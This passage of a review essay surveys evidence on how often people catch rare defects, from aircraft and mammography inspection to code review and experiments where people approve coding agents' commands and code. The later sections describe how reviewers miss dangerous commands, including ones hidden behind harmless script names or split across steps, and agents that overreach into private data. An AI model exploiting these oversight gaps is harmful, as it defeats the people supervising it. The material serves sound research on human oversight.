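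Search probably fails more often because people see fine detail only in a small area around the point they are looking at. They have to move their gaze over the whole surface, and nothing warns them when they skip a spot. They also have to decide when they have looked enough. But once they have found something suspicious, they can shine a light on it, use a magnifier or compare it with a standard. The video method somewhat exaggerates the difference, because an inspector who looked straight at a crack without noticing it would also have moved on. Some of these "search failures" were therefore what Kundel called recognition errors.

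In one task on the aircraft itself, eleven inspectors checked 98 small metal brackets, 24 of which were cracked. On average, they found 70% of the cracked brackets and wrongly marked 4% of the sound ones. Their 30% miss rate was at the top of the usual 20% to 30% range.

The researchers also listed 13 flaws they considered easy to detect, and the inspectors reported only 72% of these. All twelve inspectors reported one of them, a frame that had cracked right through, but only three reported another clearly visible crack about five inches above it. Some may have stopped looking after they found the big crack, and others may have seen the second one but not bothered to report it. One inspector said there was no sense in looking further because the whole frame would need repair anyway. The detection rate for easy flaws rises to 79% if the two smaller cracks beside the broken frame are excluded.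 Someone who rejects an agent's change because of one glaring bug could also see no sense in looking further, which is fine only if the agent then rewrites the whole change.

Knowing where to look helped, but it also caused misses. Most of the inspectors who found two particular cracks said the cracks were in a well-known trouble spot. Another inspector was so sure he would find a crack in a certain place that he fetched a magnifying glass, but he missed a clearly visible 1.5-inch crack three inches away. The instructions for one area included a drawing of a typical crack. The aircraft had a crack in exactly that position, partly hidden by other parts, and seven of the twelve inspectors missed it. Some of them had only glanced at the instructions before starting.

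It is also hard to predict who will be good at this work. The inspector who found the fewest cracks in the panels reported 12 of the 13 easy flaws on the aircraft, one of the best results. In a separate experiment with the same kind of panel, 12 qualified inspectors found 50% of the cracks, and 12 mechanics and other maintenance workers found 45%. Airport screeners also vary a great deal. In the paper by See and colleagues, Ann Speed describes studies of more than 1,000 US security officers in which researchers looked for tests that would identify the best officers. No test or group of tests, including measures of eyesight and general intelligence, explained more than 4% of the variation in accuracy. An employer who wants to know how well someone checks an agent's work would therefore have to test that person on that work.

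### Time on task in breast screening

Radiologists in experiments often become less likely to report an abnormality as a session goes on. In *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*, Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues (2014) re-analyzed six studies in which radiologists read prepared sets of images. The detection rate fell by 8 percentage points over 100 chest X-rays and by 41 points over 100 chest CT scans, which scrolled past at a fixed speed. Detection did not clearly fall in shorter sessions with mammograms from 27 or 50 women, and it improved over the set of 27.

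In these experiments, between 41% and 76% of the cases contained an abnormality, and no patient's health depended on the answer. In real breast screening, about 1% of women have cancer. The protocol of a large English trial, *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, describes the work as "highly skilled, pressurised and repetitive, but frequently intellectually nonchallenging". These conditions seem very likely to produce a vigilance decrement.

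*Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) reported a trial involving 1,194,147 women at 46 screening centers. In England, two specialists read each woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for further tests. They normally go through a batch in the same order, so if both get tired, they are tired for the same women. For each batch, software chose at random whether the two readers read it in the same order or in opposite orders. With opposite orders, one reader would be fresh for the women whom the other read when tired, which should have increased the number of cancers found if fatigue was causing misses.

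The 360 readers found cancer in 0.88% of women when they worked in opposite orders and in 0.87% when they worked in the same order. The difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.04 percentage points).

The researchers also compared the first reader's decisions at different points in a batch, an analysis they had not originally planned. The odds of finding a cancer were almost the same for the first woman and the 40th (odds ratio 0.99, 95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.05). But the share of women whom the first reader wanted to recall fell from 6.4% at the first position to 4.6% at the 40th. Differences between the women probably don't explain the fall, because the software had reversed the first reader's order in about half of the batches. After the second reading and the settling of disagreements, the centers recalled about 4.2% of women overall.

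This first analysis could not count cancers that both readers had missed. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, added cancers found through symptoms within three years of screening. They also combined batches that a reader had worked through without a 20-minute break into sessions of up to 200 women. Detection again did not decline significantly. The recall rate fell from 4.66% at the start of a session to 3.24% at the 200th woman, after adjustment for age and earlier screening. The average time per woman fell from 74 seconds to 55.

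The finding of "no significant decline" is less certain over 200 women than over 40. The analysis estimated that the odds of detection changed by a factor of 0.998 for every five extra women, with a confidence interval from 0.994 to 1.0008. Over a session of 200, this compounds to a fall in the odds of roughly 8%, with an interval from a fall of about 21% to a rise of about 3%. The data rule out a collapse like the one in the CT experiment, but a modest decline is possible.

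The fall in recalls looks like the stricter criterion that laboratory studies find late in a watch. It may have led to few or no missed cancers because the readers recalled women so readily to begin with. Only about one in five of the women the centers recalled turned out to have cancer. A slightly stricter reader passes over the least suspicious cases they would otherwise have recalled, and very few of those are cancers.

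In Norway, a stricter criterion did seem to reduce the number of cancers found. Researchers examined records of 148 radiologists reading mammograms from 610,104 women. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2024) report that over the first 100 cases of a session, false recalls fell by 10 per 1,000 women and cancers found fell by 0.2 per 1,000, or one cancer for every 50 false recalls avoided. Nobody had randomized the order of cases, so the radiologists may have put off difficult ones. Still, the comparison suggests that a stricter criterion does least harm when the checker raises many false alarms. In Project A, 32 of the checker's 52 rejections were correct. That checker rejects few steps on weak suspicion, so a stricter criterion would probably make it miss more bad steps.

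The English readers may have held up better than people in laboratories for several reasons. Short sessions might explain the first analysis, since a batch of 40 takes only 20 to 30 minutes. They don't explain the second one well, because 200 women took most readers more than two hours. The readers were also very experienced. They had to read at least 5,000 cases a year, and every month their centers reviewed cancers that had appeared between screenings. Such feedback comes much later than what helped Mackworth's observers in the clock test, but readers still learn from it that they miss cancers.

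Control over the pace may matter more. The readers decided how long to spend on each woman's mammograms and when to take a break. A study of 22 airport screeners, described in the 2024 paper, fits this explanation. Screeners who could work for up to an hour, stopping when they liked, caught as many planted threats as those who worked the usual 20 minutes. Their performance showed little sign of declining over time when bags arrived at a low or medium rate, but it did decline when the rate was high. Neither the trial nor the Norwegian study varied the readers' experience, feedback or control over the pace, so it is unknown how much each contributed.

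A detection rate can be steady but low. In an undercover test at airports, cited in the 2024 paper, screeners missed more than 70% of mock knives, guns and explosives. Breast screening has a much higher detection rate. Among the women in the 2024 analysis, screening found 8,761 cancers and another 2,046 surfaced within three years, which suggests that the two readers together detected about 81%. Some of the later cancers were probably not visible at the time of screening, so the readers may have caught a larger share of those they could have seen. Counting any cancers that never reached the records would lower the figure.

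### Sorting abstracts

Most of this evidence comes from people inspecting objects and images, but checking an agent's work involves a lot of reading. The closest large set of professional judgments about text comes from systematic reviews, in which researchers try to collect every study on a medical question. They search databases and read thousands of abstracts (short summaries) to decide which studies might be relevant. The relevant studies are the rare targets, and a miss means wrongly excluding one.

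*Error rates of human reviewers during abstract screening in systematic reviews* (Wang, Nayfeh and colleagues, 2020) analyzed 25 reviews from one US research center. The 86 reviewers (the paper also gives 85) made 329,332 decisions, 278,934 of them about abstracts. Two people independently read each of the 139,467 abstracts, and the team read the full article if either person included it. The error rate for abstracts was 10.76% overall and ranged from about 6% to 21% between medical fields.

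Wang's team counted a decision as an error if it disagreed with the final list of studies in the review. This makes reviewers look worse in one respect, because passing a promising abstract counted as an error if the full article turned out to be unsuitable, even when nothing in the abstract showed that. The team acknowledges that abstracts often leave out the necessary information and that such errors are not the reviewer's fault.

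In another respect, the final list makes reviewers look better. If both readers excluded a relevant study, it never reached the list, and the analysis counted both decisions as correct. At least one of the two readers had therefore accepted each study on the list, so the measured detection rate for a single reader could not have been below 50%, however careless the readers were.

The paper does not say how many of the errors were misses, but its other figures set a limit. On average, 5.48% of the abstracts led to a study on the final list. At most one of the two decisions about each of these could be a wrong exclusion, so recorded misses made up at most 2.74% of all decisions. At least 8 of the 10.76 percentage points must then have been wrong inclusions, which cost time but do not lose a study. (This is approximate, because the published percentages are weighted averages across the 25 reviews.)

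The instructions also encouraged people to include doubtful abstracts, or at least gave them little reason not to, since a full reading would follow. Someone who excluded every abstract would have found no relevant studies but had an error rate of only 5.48%, about half that of the real reviewers. The reviewers' error rate of 10.76% is therefore a poor guide to how many faults a person would catch when reading an agent's work. To estimate that, researchers would need abstracts whose relevance they had established independently of the people they were testing.

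### Rates by task

The table below lists detection rates and total error rates in separate columns because converting one to the other requires the prevalence and the false alarm rate. The FAA figures are averages across inspectors. The mammography row gives the combined result of two readers after any disagreements were settled, and its false alarm rate comes from the 2016 results. A dash means the source gives no usable figure.

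| Task | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Total error rate | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Foil tabs for nuclear weapons | 85% | 35% | – | See |
| Cracks in aircraft test panels | 46% | 3% | – | FAA |
| Cracked brackets in an aircraft | 70% | 4% | – | FAA |
| Easily detectable aircraft flaws | 72% | – | – | FAA |
| Screening mammograms | about 81% | about 3% | – | Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2024) |
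| Mock weapons in an undercover airport test | under 30% | – | – | Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2024) |
| Underwater welds, by eye | – | – | 47% | Leach and Morris |
| Underwater welds, with magnetic particles | – | – | 24% | Leach and Morris |
| Abstracts for systematic reviews | – | – | 10.76% | Wang and colleagues |
| Most industrial inspection | – | – | 20% to 30%, probably mostly misses | See and colleagues |
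| Very simple accept-or-reject tasks | – | – | at least 0.1% | See and colleagues |

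## Controlled experiments on finding defects in code

Unlike a crack, a fault in code often can't be recognized by its appearance alone. To see that a line should read "at least 2" instead of "more than 2", a reviewer has to know what the program is supposed to do. Software researchers have tested how well people find faults since the 1970s, usually by planting them or reusing programs whose faults they already knew. In three experiments from the past decade, average detection rates ranged from 17% to 61%, depending on the kind of fault and how the reviewers encountered it.

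### Reading code and running it

*Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies* (Basili and Selby, 1985; journal version 1987) compared looking for faults by reading a program with looking for them by running it. The participants, 42 students and 32 professionals from NASA and a computer services company, searched small programs that contained 34 faults in all. The original programmers had made some of these faults, and the rest were planted.

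Each person used three methods. In code reading, they worked out what each small part of the program did, combined these findings into a description of the whole program, and compared that description with the specification. In functional testing, they wrote test cases from the specification and ran them. In structural testing, they studied the code and wrote tests until every statement had run at least once.

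The professionals found the most faults, and the most per hour, by reading. This is a little surprising, because they had mainly used functional testing in their jobs and the programs had no comments. In one group of students, reading and functional testing did equally well and both beat structural testing, while the other group showed no difference between the methods. Roper, Wood and Miller, in *An Empirical Evaluation of Defect Detection Techniques*, ran at least the fifth version of this experiment, with 47 students, and found the three methods broadly similar.

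So reading code can be comparable to testing it, at least for small programs. But the readers in these experiments had to reconstruct what the program did, which is much more work than scrolling through a change and accepting it.

Reading also found more interface faults, where two parts of a program don't fit together, while functional testing found more control faults, such as a wrong condition in a branch. An agent has often run the tests before it asks a person to approve its work, so the defects left for that person to find are mostly silent ones. Basili and Selby's results give some reason to hope that a careful reader will catch some of these. Readers also estimated most accurately how many faults they had found, and functional testers least accurately.

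### Team size and individual reviewers

In the 1990s, many companies held formal inspections, in which several developers read the same code separately and then met to go through it. In *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) tested how many people this takes. They worked with a team at Lucent Technologies that was building a compiler for telephone-switching software. Over 18 months the team carried out 88 inspections, which covered about 300 lines of code on average.

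For each inspection, the researchers randomly drew reviewers from a pool of 11 experienced developers. They also randomly chose whether one or two teams would inspect the code and whether each team would have one, two or four reviewers. When there were two teams, the code's author sometimes had to repair the defects the first team found before the second team began.

One reviewer working alone did worst, and the project dropped that arrangement after seven inspections. But four reviewers found no more defects than two. Splitting four people into two pairs, or a pair into two individuals, made no difference either. Repairing defects between sessions brought no clear benefit, and with two-person teams it raised the typical wait from 10 working days to 20.

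Four reviewers did no better than two, which is hard to explain because reviewers rarely found the same defects. In a typical inspection, no two reviewers noted the same defect. If two people each find half of the defects independently, a third of the defects they find should be on both lists. If each finds only 10%, about one in twenty should be on both. The low overlap therefore hints that each reviewer found only a small share of the defects, but this evidence is weak because a typical 300-line piece yielded only three or four. Reviewers may instead have looked for different things. Either way, two more reviewers should have found considerably more defects.

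Porter and colleagues suspect that the meetings were partly the cause. Larger teams rejected a larger share of the issues that reviewers brought to them, possibly including some real defects. Chance may also have contributed, since there were only 13 inspections with four reviewers and results varied widely within each arrangement.

Nobody knew how many defects the code contained, so the experiment gives no detection rate. The researchers tried to estimate the total from the overlap between reviewers' lists, as ecologists estimate a fish population from how many tagged fish they catch again. They gave up because the lists overlapped so little. The results show which arrangements helped reviewers find more defects, but not whether reviewers found most of the defects under any of them.

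Only 13% of the issues the reviewers noted before the meetings were true defects. Microsoft researchers similarly reported in 2015 that about 15% of review comments indicated a possible defect, and they took this as a sign that reviews often fail to find bugs. *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs*, a post on the blog Entropic Thoughts, points out that this figure does not measure the detection rate, because a reviewer who caught every bug could still write mostly about style.

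The same group then looked for what explained the large differences between inspections. In *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections*, Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) accounted for about half of the variation using the size of the code, the part of the compiler it belonged to and whether either of two particular developers was on the team. Team size and the number of sessions added almost nothing to the explanation (p = 0.6 and p = 0.5). The presence of one of the two developers accounted for about thirteen times as much variation as team size.

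Part of the effect comes from the code rather than the checking, because larger pieces of code contain more defects to find. The researchers also picked the two developers out of eleven because they stood out in this data set, which probably exaggerates their influence. But the reviewers did differ in plausible ways. Two raised few issues, which suggests a strict criterion, and two others raised many issues that the meetings mostly rejected. A company that wants better checking may therefore gain more from identifying its good reviewers than from adding people.

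### Which file comes first

A change to a program often touches several files, and review tools usually list them alphabetically. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) tested whether the order of the files affects what reviewers find. They wrote a change of five files, each about 50 lines long, and planted one bug in the first file and another in the last. For about half of the 106 participants, most of them software developers, they swapped the two files. They told everyone to review the code as usual and did not mention any bugs.

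One bug was an unchecked boundary. According to the documentation, customers at membership levels 2 to 4 should get a 10% discount, but the code gave level 2 customers no discount. The other was a missing "break" statement, which made the program continue into the next case and double the shipping cost for British customers.

Spadini, Palomba and colleagues (2019), in *Test-Driven Code Review*, had asked a related question about tests, the extra code programmers write to check that the main code works. Some reviewers advise reading the tests first, because they show what the main code is meant to do. The experiment involved 93 developers, and the researchers analyzed reviews by 92 of them. Some reviews showed the tests first and others the main code first, with a button to switch between them, while a third version showed only the main code. Each change contained four or five bugs.

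| Bug | Detection rate, shown first | Detection rate, shown later | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unchecked boundary | 61% | 36% | Fregnan and colleagues |
| Missing "break" | 52% | 43% | Fregnan and colleagues |
| Bugs in the tests | 40% | 17% | Spadini and colleagues |
| Bugs in the main code | 33% | 28% | Spadini and colleagues |

All four rates were higher when reviewers saw the faulty code first, but only the differences for the unchecked boundary and for bugs in the tests were statistically significant. Fregnan and colleagues report 64% lower odds of finding the boundary bug when the faulty code did not come first. This means the chance of finding it fell by about 40%, from 61% to 36%.

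Reading the tests first therefore helped reviewers find bugs in the tests and did not noticeably affect how well they found bugs in the main code. But reviewers who began with the tests noticed only 8% of the maintainability problems in the main code, such as misleading names, compared with 21% for those who began with the main code. Starting with the tests seems to have shifted reviewers' attention without increasing it much.

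In the five-file experiment, reviewers kept the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. This looks like a milder form of the search errors found in radiology and aircraft inspection. Most reviewers were unaware of it, and about three quarters said afterwards that a bug's position had not affected whether they found it.

The results showed no sign that some participants were better at finding bugs than others. If finding one bug were unrelated to finding the other, about 25 people should have found both, and 26 did. Thirty people found neither. Two bugs per person is a weak test of ability, so this doesn't contradict the differences among reviewers at Lucent. But it does suggest that catching one bug is poor evidence that a reviewer will catch the next.

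Working reviewers may well do worse than these figures suggest. Both teams excluded participants who made no remarks and spent little time on the review (less than ten minutes for Fregnan and colleagues, five minutes or less for Spadini and colleagues). Spadini and colleagues also reminded participants throughout that they were looking for bugs, and put far more bugs in the code than real changes contain. Even so, their reviewers missed about two thirds of the bugs in the main code. On the other hand, everyone was reading unfamiliar code, and people who know a project well would probably have caught more.

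### Splitting a change into smaller ones

If people pay less attention to the end of a long change, splitting it up might help. Di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues (2018), in *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, tested this with 28 professional developers and graduate students. The participants first added three features to a small arcade game to get to know it. They then reviewed about 100 changed lines in seven files, which contained three planted bugs. The changes did two unrelated jobs, giving one of the enemies a new way of choosing its moves and reorganizing some existing code. Half of the participants received both jobs in one pull request, and the other half received a separate pull request for each.

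Reviewers did not find more bugs when the work was split into two pull requests. The 14 people with a single pull request found 20 of 42 possible bugs (48%), and the 14 with two found 17 (40%). The difference could easily be chance (p = 0.6). With so few people, the true effect of splitting could lie anywhere between a drop of about 26 percentage points and a gain of about 12. The result is evidence against a large benefit, though a modest one remains possible. Review times were also similar.

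The split did reduce false alarms, from six to one. A reviewer of the combined change might, for example, wrongly object that only one class used a certain method. Seven false alarms is a small sample, but splitting plausibly helps because someone who reads one job at a time has fewer unrelated details to confuse. For a person approving an agent's steps, fewer false alarms would mean less needless rework, even if just as many bugs got through.

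One of the three bugs defeated almost everybody. Only one person in 28 found it, and an average over three bugs hides this.

A hundred lines is already a small change, and the participants who received it as two pull requests still read all of it in one sitting. Splitting a thousand-line change might help more, but splitting thirty lines into six pieces of five might make a defect harder to find if it lies in how the pieces fit together.

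Project histories cover a much wider range of sizes, although nobody assigned the sizes at random. In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) examined 330,343 pull requests from 182 software projects. For each file in a pull request, they checked whether the next change to that file was a bug fix. The next change was a bug fix for more than 60% of files in pull requests of two or three files, 35% in pull requests of ten, and over 59% in those with more than twenty. They suggest that very small changes give reviewers too little context.

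That may be true, but the data can't establish it. Across pull requests of all sizes, 57% of the files later needed a bug fix, which seems far too many to blame on faults the reviewers had missed. Many of the fixes probably concerned older code in the same file. Developers also make different kinds of change in small and large pull requests, so the files may have differed from the start. File position had a small effect in the expected direction, with the share needing a fix rising from 56.7% for files in first place to 61.5% for files in thirtieth.

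Reviewing code in small pieces has therefore not been proven to improve defect detection. Di Biase and colleagues found no improvement, and the pull-request records don't show that the smallest changes are the safest. Small pieces may still be easier to discuss, reject and redo.

### Reading speed

Much of the usual advice about how fast to review code comes from records of 2,500 reviews by 50 developers at Cisco over ten months ending in 2006. Smart Bear, which sells the tool the developers used, described the reviews in an article on CM Crossroads, a website for software developers. It recommended reviewing no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time, at no more than about 500 lines an hour, for no longer than 60 to 90 minutes.

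These limits would make step-by-step approval slow. At 400 lines an hour, one person would need 250 hours to read the 100,000-line compiler that Carlini's agents wrote in two weeks. With one 90-minute session each working day, that would take about eight months.

The evidence for the limits is weaker than their precision suggests. Smart Bear counted the defects that reviewers logged per thousand lines and used this number to measure how well they had reviewed. The number fell sharply in reviews of more than 200 lines. This could be because people read long changes less carefully, or because long changes contain more routine code with fewer defects. Calculating a detection rate would require knowing how many defects the code contained.

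The link between reading speed and defects found is also hard to interpret. Reviewers who read slowly logged more defects per line, but finding a defect also slows a reviewer down, because they have to stop, think and write it up. Porter and colleagues left preparation time out of their model for this reason. In their data, preparation time was only weakly correlated with the number of defects found (0.26). Speed probably matters to some extent, since someone who reads 1,000 lines an hour can't be following much of the logic, but the Cisco records can't show how fast reviewers can read before they start missing more defects.

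In a result that bears directly on AI agents, reviewers found hardly any defects in the roughly 15% of reviews where the author had added notes explaining the change. The authors may have noticed and fixed their own mistakes while writing the notes, or the reviewers may have checked only that the code did what the notes said, without asking whether it should. Smart Bear read 300 of these reviews and decided on the first explanation, because reviewers often argued with the notes and looked at other parts of the code.

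An agent can attach a fluent explanation to every step, and the explanation may be wrong in the same way as the code. Researchers could test whether these explanations make reviewers less careful by planting errors in the code and checking whether reviewers catch fewer of them when an explanation is included.

### Bugs planted in AI-written code

Most of these experiments used code written by people. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) describes an early experiment with AI-written code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had produced. Other contractors, paid to review code, caught about a quarter of the inserted bugs, while CriticGPT, a model OpenAI had trained to criticize code, caught about 85%. CriticGPT also reported problems that did not exist. People who worked with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone and raised fewer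 false alarms.

The models in that experiment are long out of date, and today's would presumably do better. The result for the unaided reviewers should hold for longer, since people have not changed. It is fairly close to the 28% to 33% that Spadini and colleagues measured for bugs in the main code, but the two experiments used different code and different bugs, so the agreement may be partly luck.

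The mix of faults that people have to find has changed. A missing "break" or an unchecked boundary is a typical human mistake, and a modern agent or its tests will often catch it before anyone reviews the code. The faults that remain are likely to be harder to find, more like the arcade-game bug that only one participant found. They are also rarer. Every reviewer in the planted-bug experiments of 2018 to 2022 had at least two bugs to find in a few hundred lines or less, whereas the checker in Project A would read 1,500 lines (50 steps of thirty lines each) for every bad step.

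The reviewers in these experiments also checked finished code with no program waiting for their answer, unlike a developer who supervises an agent while it works.

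## Experiments on people approving what an AI system proposes

Many coding agents ask for permission before they run a command. The person sees a line or two of text and can approve the command with one key press, usually while thinking about something else. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) warned that people who answer many such prompts develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention. Five months later, the company published an experiment that measured how often people catch a dangerous command.

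### One dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how the company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. The testers did coding work in a test environment and answered permission prompts. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command appeared in place of one routine prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text had changed, so nothing dangerous ran even if the tester approved it.

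The testers refused the command 143 times, a detection rate of 13.6%. Anthropic compared them with "auto mode", in which a classifier (an automatic check that separates risky actions from safe ones) decides instead of the person. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, while the testers refused only 6 that it allowed.

People also did worse in longer sessions. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. At 5%, someone checking Project A would catch 2 of its 40 bad steps.

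With this many testers, chance can't have moved the average far (the 95% confidence interval is about 12% to 16%), but it is much less certain that the figure applies to developers at work. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose, and some may have guessed that a test environment would not let them do real damage. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, found that how closely people watch an agent depends on how risky the task feels, how much they trust the agent, and how tired or rushed they are. So a developer whose agent is about to change a live customer database would probably check more carefully than these testers did.

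Other features of the study should have made the testers more careful than usual. They knew they were being evaluated, and they answered prompts for only one session, whereas regular users do so for months. The study could therefore overstate or understate how often people catch dangerous commands, but I doubt that low stakes alone explain a rate this low. Even if people caught four times as many dangerous commands on their own projects, they would still approve almost half of them.

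Anthropic calls these people "professional testers" in its text but "paid developers" in a chart caption, which Willison (2026) quotes in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. The difference matters because someone who seldom types commands may not see what a dangerous one would do. Anthropic does not say what the commands were.

The decline over the session is more doubtful than the average. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and Anthropic does not say whether it randomized the command's position. People who approve everything immediately get through more prompts than people who read each one, so the late group may have contained more hasty testers from the start. The size of that group is also unknown.

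A real decline would still fit the laboratory evidence. After 50 harmless prompts, a tester has learned that dangerous ones are rare. By the usual signal detection formulas, the detection rate would fall from 17% to 5% if the tester's criterion for calling a prompt dangerous became 0.7 stricter, a slightly smaller shift than in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment. Some approvals may also have been accidental, but there is no record that testers could take one back, and with a real command it might be too late to do so.

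Anthropic gives no false alarm rate for the testers, so readers can't calculate their d′ or criterion. The classifier's false alarms matter too, since it would be little use if it blocked a lot of routine work. Anthropic also had an interest in a favorable comparison, because it was announcing that auto mode would become the default on most of its plans. And the comparison used clearly dangerous commands, which such a classifier is built to stop. These caveats don't explain why 910 people approved a clearly dangerous command. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that it would still have let 11% of the harmful actions through.

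### When people expect danger

People do much better when they know that threats are coming. Alex Wauters, a software developer, made a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. The game warns players about threats, which make up about 34% of the commands they see. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analyzed 409,000 of the players' decisions. The average player caught about two thirds of the threats. Players caught 88% of the obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes everything on the disk.

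The players chose to play a game about agent security, so they probably knew more about the subject than most people, and the game used different commands from Anthropic's study. But the gap between 88% and 13.6% is hard to explain by knowledge alone. Most of the testers probably approved the dangerous command because they weren't reading closely or weren't expecting anything dangerous.

Some of the game's threats were much harder to catch. Players most often missed a command to run a stored script named "analyze", which got past them 65% of the time. The prompt showed only this harmless name, but the agent's history, just above it, showed that the script sent data to an outside server. Players missed 52.5% of the threats hidden behind a script name, compared with 28.4% of similar attacks that were not hidden this way. An agent could also change a script in one step and run it in another,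 so that neither step looks wrong by itself.

Catching threats often meant blocking safe commands too. Players blocked a harmless command that clears out a folder of generated files 45% of the time. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested people who do not work in software as they supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, appointments and a trip to the airport. Eleven of the agent's 18 actions were necessary for the day's tasks, and seven overreached, such as reading the user's bank transactions. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and 5.9% of the necessary ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.8 and a c of about 0.7. They spent 142 seconds on the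 18 decisions, or about eight seconds per decision.

One of the seven was a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 allowed. They may have noticed that nobody had asked for the call but welcomed the help, in which case allowing it was not a failure to detect it. Excluding the call raises the detection rate to 68%.

Another 35 people first set rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They could always allow each kind, never allow it or decide each time, and most of their choices were to decide each time. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 11, but people approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the first group. The comparison is imperfect because Yan added some people to the rules group after random assignment had ended, and its members did not all see the same prompts.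 It still does not support the hope that people will look harder at each prompt if they get fewer.

### Silent defects in an agent's code

A person who approves code has more to read than someone who approves a command, and usually more time. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people who knew at least basic Python six short tasks each. In each task, a coding agent wrote one function. Participants could read and edit it, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They could submit it once it passed some automatic checks, and the instructions explained that these checks covered only basic functionality.

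Of each participant's six functions, two were correct, two failed the checks and had a comment pointing out the problem, and two had silent defects. Participants resolved the defect in 28 of the 71 silent-defect tasks with usable results (39%). In four more they recognized the defect but failed to fix it, so the detection rate was about 45%.

Results varied widely between functions. One function added up members' bills but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, and 9 of 12 people (75%) resolved this defect. Another was supposed to merge overlapping classes in the same room, but it also merged classes when one ended exactly as the next began. Only 1 of 12 (8%) resolved that defect, although the mistake was a single extra character. Given this range, the 39% average is a poor guide to how people would do with other defects.

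Participants rarely suspected that they had missed anything. In 79% of the failures, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was between 3.8 and 4.5 for every function, regardless of how many people caught its defect. A manager therefore couldn't find the bad approvals by asking checkers how sure they were. Asking how thoroughly they had checked would help a little more, since participants rated themselves 4.1 on average when they resolved the defect and 3.5 when they didn't. But this rating was mainly useful when compared with the same person's other ratings.

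Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. People who find a defect also need time to repair it, so the difference doesn't mean that five more minutes would have been enough to resolve the defect in the others. Participants spent an average of 8.7 minutes on the function with the lowest success rate and 6.1 minutes on the one with the highest.

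Records of participants' actions help explain why they missed defects. They went beyond the required checks in 65 of the 71 tasks, but often only by rerunning the example from the instructions or asking the agent to check its own work. In 35 tasks (49%), they produced evidence that could expose the defect, and they recognized the defect in 30 of those (86%). In the other five, they misread the evidence.

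These proportions are close to those for the FAA's aircraft inspectors (52% and 84%). The match is surely a coincidence, but in both studies most failures happened during the search. In this study, that usually meant people never ran a test that would have revealed the defect.

After the first three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had done. They resolved 27.8% of the silent defects before this feedback and 51.4% after it. They checked about as often, but they targeted their checks better and interpreted the results more accurately. Every participant received feedback, so practice may explain part of the gain. One participant said that failing a task made them suspect a trap in the questions. Developers at work rarely get such a clear warning so soon after a mistake.

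Visible failures may also have made people more alert, but only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came directly after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 (9.1%) when a correct function came in between. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the evidence suggestive. People who met the silent defect before the visible failure resolved 39%. If the effect of a visible failure had simply worn off, the six people should have done about as well, so their much lower rate suggests that chance or differences between the people and tasks played a part.

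Programming skill seemed to help. Self-described beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers resolved 57%, but there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

### Automation bias

None of these experiments compared an AI's proposal with the same proposal from a person, so they can't show whether people are less careful because an AI made it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by a large group of experts, people with automation bias rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. Radiology is a good field for testing this bias because researchers who know the correct reading of an image can give experts wrong advice about it.

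In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. For each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested rating that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
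| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced readers did better, but even the most experienced were wrong more often than right when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Diagnostic Imaging notes that the researchers did not test how the radiologists performed without AI, so the two columns describe different mammograms. The 12 with wrong suggestions may have been harder to begin with, though that seems unlikely to explain a fall of 60 percentage points.

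In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the English breast screening program, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI and then, six weeks later, the same cases with a commercial AI system that marked suspicious areas. For 14 cancers that the system failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. On these cases, the readers also looked at slightly fewer places per second when using the AI, which fits a less active search.

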